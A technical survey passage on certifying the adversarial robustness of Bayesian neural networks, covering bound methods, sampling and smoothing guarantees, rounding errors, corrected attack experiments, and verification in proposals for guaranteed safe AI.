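The rows cannot be ranked against each other because they differ in training and in what the certificate covers. The large radii from 2021 were obtained with robust training and a certificate that covers only a short list of networks. *BNN-DP* covers the whole posterior, but its BNNs were trained with ordinary variational methods. A natural next experiment would be to apply it to BNNs trained with the robust likelihood.

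On the convolutional networks, the functional Lagrangian certified larger radii than *BNN-DP*, for example 0.00019 against 0.00011 on CIFAR-10 with a cut at five standard deviations. It took 251 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for *BNN-DP*. Adams and colleagues attribute the larger radii to the part of the posterior that the cut leaves out. That is plausible for a cut at three standard deviations, but a cut at five keeps between 95% and 99% of the Gaussian mass in these networks, so the missing mass alone probably does not explain radii more than 1.5 times as large. The functional Lagrangian's exact treatment of the softmax may also contribute.

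### Depth and width

The 2024 tests of depth and width on MNIST concern P_safe, not the averaged decision. With ordinary training and ε = 0.001, Wicker and colleagues obtained lower bounds above 0.7 for all networks with one hidden layer, whatever their width, but had trouble with deeper ones. With robust training they could use ε = 0.03, and the bounds began to fall only for wide networks with three layers. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the bounds after ordinary training as low even at ε = 0.001, so the results seem to depend on details of the set-up.)

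The fully connected networks in *BNN-DP* show the same pattern for the averaged decision. In the MNIST results given earlier, making a single hidden layer eight times as wide reduced the radius by only 13%, while adding a second layer of 64 neurons halved it and a third layer cut the remaining radius by more than half. Some of this decline may be real, because deeper BNNs can have adversarial examples at smaller distances.

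### Which losses better relaxations could remove

Some limits would remain even if a verifier could compute the exact range of every class probability over an input region and a weight box, with no loss from the activation functions, the products of weights and inputs, or the softmax. The boxes would still have to contain most of the posterior, which becomes harder as the number of weights grows. They would also still contain extreme networks, and the bound would still allow the adversary a different input for each box.

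The two-weight network from the earlier sections shows the effect of posterior variance alone, because IBP is exact for it. The table uses one box of ±2.5 standard deviations and varies the standard deviations of both weights.

| Standard deviations | True minimum | Lower bound from the box |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.857 | 0.779 |
| As before | 0.855 | 0.715 |
| Twice as large | 0.847 | 0.596 |

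The true minimum hardly changes, since networks above and below the mean largely balance out, but the bound falls by 0.18. This is because the worst network in the box gets worse, and the bound uses its output for every network in the box.

With ideal multipliers, the only slack in the functional Lagrangian bound would come from the truncation, and with exact value functions the *BNN-DP* bound would be exact. Better relaxations can therefore tighten the bounds from these two methods much more than those from weight boxes. Layer-by-layer averaging also avoids the product terms.

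The softmax is a burden that ordinary verification does not have, and it becomes heavier with more classes. Suppose the required class leads every rival by 5 in the logits of some network, but the verifier can prove a lead of only 3. For a single network this is enough. For an average, the verifier needs the probability as well:

| Number of classes | Probability with a lead of 5 | Probability with a lead of 3 |
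|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 0.691 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.169 |

With 100 classes, a lower bound of 0.169 on the predicted class's probability can prove the decision if the upper bound for every other class is below 0.169, but a small amount of unaccounted-for posterior mass can make the proof fail.

No relaxation can certify a decision that is not robust. When a verifier fails to certify the decisions of a BNN without robust training, it is often unclear how much of the failure is due to the verifier and how much to the BNN's own lack of robustness.

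### Verification of fixed-weight networks in 2026

Results on ordinary networks indicate how far verification can scale without the average over weights. The main track of the 2026 verification competition had 3,373 instances on 467 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The networks included residual networks with 3.6 million parameters that classify images into 200 classes. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, although some of its 18 instances allow only a single pixel to change.

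Results on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison between BNNs and ordinary networks. In a benchmark of convolutional networks trained with recent forms of certified training, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255. The convolutional BNN of 2021 had a certified accuracy of about 50% at half that radius. The newer network benefited from five more years of progress in training, and in 2021 Wicker and colleagues considered their result comparable to the best for ordinary networks.

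Ordinary networks also lose accuracy when trained for robustness. When Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, trained the same architecture for ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 57.2% and its certified accuracy 35.5%. Verification is also slow. On a wider network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second time limit on 14% of the test images.

Much of the progress comes from branch-and-bound search. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, runs an attack and then linear bound propagation with optimised slopes, but no branch and bound. It found 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total. That share understates what simple bounds can do, because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 benchmarks and some benchmarks leave out instances that plain CROWN can prove. Still, most certificates for BNNs use bounds without branch and bound, which probably explains part of why they lag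 behind the state of the art.

The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows one property to refer to several networks. For a BNN with a finite posterior, a user could in principle state a requirement directly on the average prediction, though the joint search would still be slow.

### Statistical guarantees for larger models

Much larger models come within reach if the guarantee may fail with a small, known probability. One option is to sample the weights but treat the inputs soundly, as Wicker and colleagues suggest in a remark about systems that draw new weights for every prediction. Let a(w) be the IBP lower bound on the required class's probability for the network w, valid on all of T. For every x in T,

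E[ p(c|x,w) ] ≥ E[ a(w) ].

The right-hand side does not involve x, so a single sample of networks covers the whole region. If we draw N independent networks, Hoeffding's inequality gives

E[ a(w) ] ≥ (average of the N bounds) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 networks and δ = 10⁻⁶, the correction is 0.083. An average bound above 0.584 then proves the decision for the full Gaussian posterior, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. As with the earlier statistical methods, the number of weights does not matter. But IBP has to give good bounds for individual networks, so the method works best after robust training. Samples from HMC are not independent and would need a different correction.

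Randomised smoothing gives up sound treatment of the inputs as well and changes the model. It adds Gaussian noise to the input and averages the predictions. Let F(x) be the BNN's averaged probability for class c. The smoothed model predicts with

G(x) = E[ F(x + n) ], where every coordinate of n is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation s.

If G(x₀) ≥ p, then at any input x whose Euclidean distance from x₀ is r,

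G(x) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The reason is that shifting the centre of the noise changes the probability of any set of inputs by a limited amount, and a half-space is the worst case. Class c therefore wins at every distance below s·Φ⁻¹(p), provided p is above one half.

The formula holds for any function F with values between 0 and 1. To estimate G(x₀), we can draw noise and weights together, run each sampled network once on its noisy image, and average the results. This works for any architecture and any posterior from which we can draw independent samples.

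Suppose s is 0.25 and the average over 100,000 such runs is 0.99. With a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives p = 0.984 and a Euclidean radius of 0.54. A maximum-norm ball of radius ε reaches a Euclidean distance of ε√d for d pixels, so the radius in the maximum norm is 0.019 for a 28×28 image and 0.0024 for a 224×224 image. The second radius is less than one colour step. Smoothing removes the limit on model size, but the maximum-norm radius still shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

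The guarantee applies only to G. If F is wrong in a tiny part of the ball, the noise almost never lands there, so G can be robust even though the original BNN has an adversarial example. The deployed system must also add the noise, so its predictions are estimates from random samples. For a BNN whose unsmoothed average is already in use, the sampling method with IBP is a more direct way to answer the original question.

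### Fewer random weights

A BNN can treat only some of its weights as random. If only the last layer is Bayesian, an ordinary network computes a feature vector h(x), and the weights that turn these features into logits have a distribution. For two classes with Gaussian last-layer weights, the verification problem becomes simple.

At any input x, the difference t between the two logits is Gaussian with some mean m(x). Because the Gaussian is symmetric around its mean and sigmoid(t) − ½ is an odd, increasing function, the average of sigmoid(t) is above one half exactly when m(x) is positive. The BNN therefore makes the same decision as the network with the mean weights, at every input and for any posterior variance. A complete verifier for fixed-weight networks can settle decision robustness on that network, with no loss from averaging over the posterior.

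The variance still affects confidence. If the mean difference is 0.5, the averaged probability is 0.62 with no variance and about 0.54 with a standard deviation of 5. A certificate of uncertainty would therefore also need bounds on the variance over T. With more than two classes, the mean weights still determine the decision if the logits are independent and have equal variances, but VI does not normally ensure this. In general, the verifier has to bound the averaged softmax, which for one Bayesian layer is the first step of the recursion in *BNN-DP*.

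Another way to reduce the randomness is to let all the weights vary, but only along a few directions:

w = w₀ + ξ₁u₁ + … + ξ_r u_r,

where w₀ and the vectors uᵢ are fixed and the ξᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. With r = 10, a box of ±3 for every ξᵢ has a mass of 0.973, however many weights the network has. Halving every interval gives 1,024 smaller boxes, a manageable number.

Sharing directions also makes the most extreme networks in the box less extreme. For a neuron with 784 equal inputs and independent weights, a ±3σ box allows pre-activations 84 standard deviations from the mean. With ten shared directions, the limit in the first layer is at most 3√10, or about 9.5. To benefit from this, a verifier has to treat the ξᵢ as ten extra inputs and keep its linear bounds in terms of them, because separate intervals for the weights would discard the correlations. The recursion in *BNN-DP*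 would again require dividing up the space of correlated weights, but this is practical if that space has ten dimensions.

Shared weights cause a related problem in convolutional layers and in transformers. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so its outputs at different positions are correlated. This correlation doesn't affect a single linear bound, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term. But if the method divides the outputs into regions, the probability of a region is no longer a product over neurons.

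Even when the weights are fixed, a transformer's attention layers take the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input, W_Q zᵢ and W_K zⱼ, and apply a softmax to the results. If the matrices W_Q and W_K have independent Gaussian entries, each vector is Gaussian for fixed inputs to the layer, but their dot product is not, so the closed formula for a Gaussian input to a ReLU does not apply.

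A transformer with a Bayesian last layer avoids this difficulty, since the two-class argument holds for any way of computing h(x), but the transformer itself still has to be verified. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers kept them small and replaced one of the usual normalisation layers with a simpler one because larger transformers are hard to verify.

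## What a certificate covers and what it leaves out

A certificate proves an inequality about a mathematical function, the average of a network's output over a stated distribution of weights. To conclude that a deployed system has no adversarial examples near a given image, one also has to assume that

1. the distribution in the proof is the right one,
2. the system really computes that average, or something close enough to it,
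3. neither rounding errors nor bugs in the verifier have changed the result,
4. the adversary stays inside the input region, and
5. the decision that stays constant is correct.

### The approximate posterior

The proof nearly always uses an approximation of the posterior. *BNN-DP*, for example, certifies BNNs trained with Gaussian variational inference. This doesn't weaken the guarantee against adversarial examples, because the deployed system uses the same approximation. However, the certificate doesn't show that exact Bayesian inference would lead to the same decision, or that the BNN's uncertainty reflects the evidence in the data.

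A certificate for the approximate posterior would carry over to the true posterior if the two distributions were close enough. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of weights. At every input, class A's average lead over class B in predicted probability differs between the two posteriors by at most 2·TV. A lead of 0.2 therefore stays positive if TV is below 0.1. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), guarantees this when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is below 0.02.

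VI minimises this divergence but does not give its value, because its training objective differs from the divergence by an unknown constant. The value is probably far above 0.02. For example, if the true posterior is a Gaussian over 100,000 weights that form 50,000 pairs, each with a correlation of only 0.1, the best approximation with independent weights has a divergence of about 250.

But distance in weight space can greatly overstate the error in predictions. Reordering the 128 neurons of a hidden layer gives a different weight vector but the same function, so the true posterior has 128! equivalent copies of every peak. A Gaussian that covers one copy has a total variation distance close to 1 from the true posterior, even if its predictions are perfect. The lack of a useful general bound on the error of VI therefore doesn't mean the error is large.

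HMC converges to the true posterior if it runs forever, but a finite run usually comes with no proof of how close it is. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, note that VI is not guaranteed to converge to the true posterior unless its objective is convex and its family of distributions contains that posterior. They put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters. Comparisons of HMC and VI, like those of Izmailov and colleagues, measure how much the two differ on test inputs but do not bound the difference over a region.

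### A finite sample of networks

Few systems can compute the exact average over a Gaussian posterior. They draw N networks and average their outputs instead. Feng and colleagues use 100. If a certificate proves that A leads B by at least D throughout T, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that A fails to lead in the sample average at one given input:

Prob( A does not lead at x ) ≤ exp( −N D²/2 ).

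With 100 networks, this is about 4 in a million for a lead of 0.5 but 61 in 100 for a lead of 0.1, which is too high to give useful protection.

If the system draws new networks for every query, the adversary has to choose the input before the draw, so the formula applies to each query, though the risk adds up over repeated attempts. If the system draws its networks once and keeps them, the adversary can search for an input on which that sample fails. The three networks described earlier fail on different parts of T. Their exact average is right everywhere, but a system that keeps only one of them has an adversarial example.

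To cover all inputs at once, the failure probabilities of all of them must add up to a small number. For stored digit images and ε = 2/255, each of the 784 pixels can take at most five values, so T contains at most 5⁷⁸⁴ images. The sample then has to satisfy

N ≥ 2 ( 784 ln 5 + ln(1/δ) ) / D²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and a single rival class, this gives:

| Certified lead D | Networks needed for one input | Networks needed for all images in T |
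|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,764 | 255,123 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 10,205 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 3,150 |

These numbers are sufficient but probably much higher than necessary, because the calculation treats neighbouring images as unrelated. For continuous inputs, the same argument can be applied to a fine grid of points, but it also needs a limit on how fast the sampled networks' outputs change between grid points.

A system that keeps its sample can avoid this problem, because a verifier can certify the sample's average directly, as Wicker and colleagues did in 2021.

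### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The proofs so far assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. Rounding affects both the network's output and the verifier's calculation.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much floating-point rounding matters for ordinary networks. The certifier multiplies ε by an upper bound on how fast the predicted class's lead can change, and issues a certificate if the lead is larger than the product. It is formally proven correct and makes no rounding errors of its own, but Murray found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates on all three 32-bit networks tested. The radii were tiny, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Euclidean distance, but rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009 with 16-bit numbers.

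Murray found no false certificates for normally trained networks at the usual test radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, but did find them when an adversary could choose the weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but the large intermediate values make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

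Murray addresses this by separately bounding how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. On most of the networks tested, this loses few certificates. The theory covers activations such as the ReLU, which a computer can evaluate without rounding, but not the sigmoid. This coverage is enough for an ordinary classifier, whose decision depends only on the logits, but a BNN verifier must also compute the softmax, and often the error function for the mass of a box.

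Rounding can easily make the computed mass of a box too large. A Gaussian weight lies within six standard deviations of its mean with probability 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed mass of the box is then 1 for any number of weights, although the true value for ten million weights is about 0.98. Using 64-bit numbers makes the error negligible here, but a sound verifier should still round every lower bound down.

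Programming errors are at least as serious. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that tools in the annual verification competition have repeatedly given wrong answers, and that ordinary neural networks still lack a fully verified proof checker, a program that independently confirms a verifier's result. They built one for binarized networks, in which every neuron outputs a single bit. Their system produced fully checked answers for 99% of the true robustness properties in their test, and the checker exposed a bug in their own solver. Verifiers for Bayesian neural networks would also benefit from a verified proof checker, given the error that Batten and colleagues found in the code for weight boxes.

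### Changes outside the ball and constant mistakes

A certificate for an ε-ball does not cover changes outside that ball. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can turn pixels at its edge from black to white, a change of 1 in the maximum norm, although a person would hardly notice. Some of these changes are easy to certify separately. For instance, brightening an image by an unknown amount t involves only a single unknown, so the methods above can handle it by treating t as the input.

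Published certificates are also centred on test images, while a deployed system receives new ones. The system can compute a certificate for each image as it arrives. If its decision is constant within distance ε of the received image, then a change of at most ε to the original image cannot have altered the decision. In the 2023 experiment, verification took about 25 seconds per digit, which is too slow for many uses.

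A certificate shows that the network's decision is constant within a ball, but that decision may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "7" has a constant decision in every ball. Murray therefore reports verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. If the verifier certifies 90% of images and the network classifies 80% correctly, verified robust accuracy could be anywhere between 70% and 80%.

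If ε is large enough, a classifier cannot label images from two different classes correctly and also keep its decision constant on the ball around each one. For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so a classifier that is constant on both balls must give both images the same label.

### The argument that Bayesian networks resist attacks

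Certification would be less necessary if averaging over a posterior made networks robust by itself. There is a theoretical argument that it does in an idealised limit.

Suppose an input has two coordinates, u and v, but all the data lie on the line v = 0, much as images of digits fill only a thin part of the space of all images. The data determine how a network behaves along the line but not away from it, so a network with the logit u + 10v fits them as well as one with u − 10v. Each is easy to attack, since at u = 1 changing v by slightly more than 0.1 in the right direction reverses the decision. If the prior is symmetric, the two networks are equally probable, and the average of their logits is u, which does not depend on v.

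In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) extend this idea to general networks. They assume unlimited data, a very large and fully trained network, a prior that favours no particular weights, and averaging over the true posterior. Every network in the posterior then fits the data perfectly, so its loss is flat along the set of possible data. For each network whose loss slopes in a direction leading off that set, they construct another that makes the same predictions on the data but has the opposite slope. They conclude that the slopes cancel and the expected gradient of the loss is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

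Showing that each network has an opposite does not quite prove that the whole average cancels. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) call the earlier claim a conjecture and prove a version of it in the follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. Their proof relies on infinitely wide BNNs behaving like Gaussian processes, and it requires the data to lie in a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. It holds for any number of training points and concerns the gradient of the network's output. In a small experiment with HMC, the average slope away from the data fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden neurons to 0.013 with 512. With ordinary training, it fell from 0.43 to 0.12.

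Even in the limit, a gradient of zero does not rule out adversarial examples. An average logit of u − 100v² is flat in the v direction at v = 0, but at u = 1 the decision changes when v exceeds 0.1. An attack that starts slightly away from v = 0 would have a nonzero gradient to follow. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to gradient-based attacks and that a poor approximation to the posterior may weaken it.

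### Experiments with corrected attacks

Carbone and colleagues also reported that real BNNs withstood attacks. On MNIST, a BNN trained with HMC still classified 97.0% of images correctly under PGD, and one trained with VI 93.8%. Feng and colleagues examined the public code and found several errors that had weakened the attack:

- The code applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the loss hardly responds to changes in the input.
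- It averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when the attack should follow the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction.
- Very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero.

After these corrections, accuracy under PGD was 2.2% for HMC and 0.07% for VI. Feng and colleagues found similar problems in two other papers that had claimed BNNs were robust.

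They then trained their own BNNs with HMC, dropout, standard VI and function-space VI, a newer variant of VI that works with distributions over functions. The attack was PGD with 40 steps, each using ten networks drawn from the posterior. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
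|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Standard VI | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space VI | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

The BNNs did no better than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy fell from about 94% to between 4% and 5% for all the BNNs tested. Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference at smaller values of ε.

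Uncertainty did not reliably expose the attacks either. In one test, half the images were adversarial and the system could reject those on which the BNN was uncertain. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Against an attack on both accuracy and uncertainty, dropout and the two kinds of VI scored between 17% and 29% on all three data sets. Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing, but HMC scored 60% on MNIST, which is better than chance. (On Fashion-MNIST it scored 41%.)

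Another attack altered out-of-distribution images, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, so that the BNN became confident about them. The system then rejected genuine digits before the altered images. A certificate of uncertainty would rule out this attack within the certified radius.

Feng and colleagues accept the theory for the infinite limit and dispute only the experiments. Carbone and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The corrected results are strong evidence because they rest on actual adversarial examples rather than failed attacks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) takes as established that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness, and develops attacks that can change both the average prediction and its uncertainty.

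Some evidence on the other side does not depend on attacks. On MNIST, Wicker found clearly larger certifiable radii for a BNN trained with VOGN, a form of VI, than for the same network with ordinary training. This may mean that the BNN was more robust, or only that its weights made the bounds tighter.

A BNN needs a certificate as much as an ordinary network does. If robust classification is the only goal, an ordinary network with certified training is the better choice because it is much easier to verify. A BNN is worth the extra work when the system acts on the network's uncertainty, for example by passing doubtful cases to a person.

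### Bounds in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Sound bounds are also part of plans for much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI should provide a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

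"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic testing. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to check. The paper considers level 8 or higher necessary for strong guarantees.

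On this scale, PGD is closest to level 5, a statistical bound to level 8, and a sound bound on a BNN's average to level 9. Decision robustness is a much less ambitious specification than those Dalrymple and colleagues mainly want to verify. It restricts only the network's output for certain inputs, whereas theirs concern the output's effects in the world.

Their text does not discuss bounds on a posterior predictive probability. But the same kind of average appears in one of their suggestions for the world model, which is to infer a distribution over theories θ from data D. The probability that an action causes harm is then

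P(harm | action, D) = Σ_θ P(harm | action, θ) P(θ | D).

The bound for weight boxes would apply to this sum too, with sets of theories in place of boxes. Any theory that the verifier has not examined must be treated as giving harm a probability of 1. If the examined theories have 99.9% of the posterior probability and each gives harm a probability of at most one in a million, the upper bound is still about 0.001, almost all of it from the unexamined theories.

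Error in the posterior also becomes a serious problem here, because a claim about harm, unlike a robustness certificate, concerns the real world. A bound computed with the wrong distribution over theories may therefore be false. The inference methods that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest converge to the true posterior as computation grows, but this convergence does not bound the error after a finite amount of computation.

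Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. BNN certificates are consistent with this, since they have covered networks with at most a few million weights. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. Murray's results suggest that this claim is too strong for normally trained networks at ordinary radii, but correct when an adversary can choose the weights.

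A further objection is that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers that the model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. The post also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a safer backup when observations contradict the model. A critical comment on the post dismisses the idea that such sound models can be tight enough to be useful. For BNNs, tightness has depended on network size. The bounds in *BNN-DP* were tight with one hidden layer but probably too wide to be useful with three.

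Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is similarly sceptical that verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI. A defender of the approach replied in the comments that engineers should design systems from the start so that their safety can be verified. Training with the robust likelihood is a small example of this.
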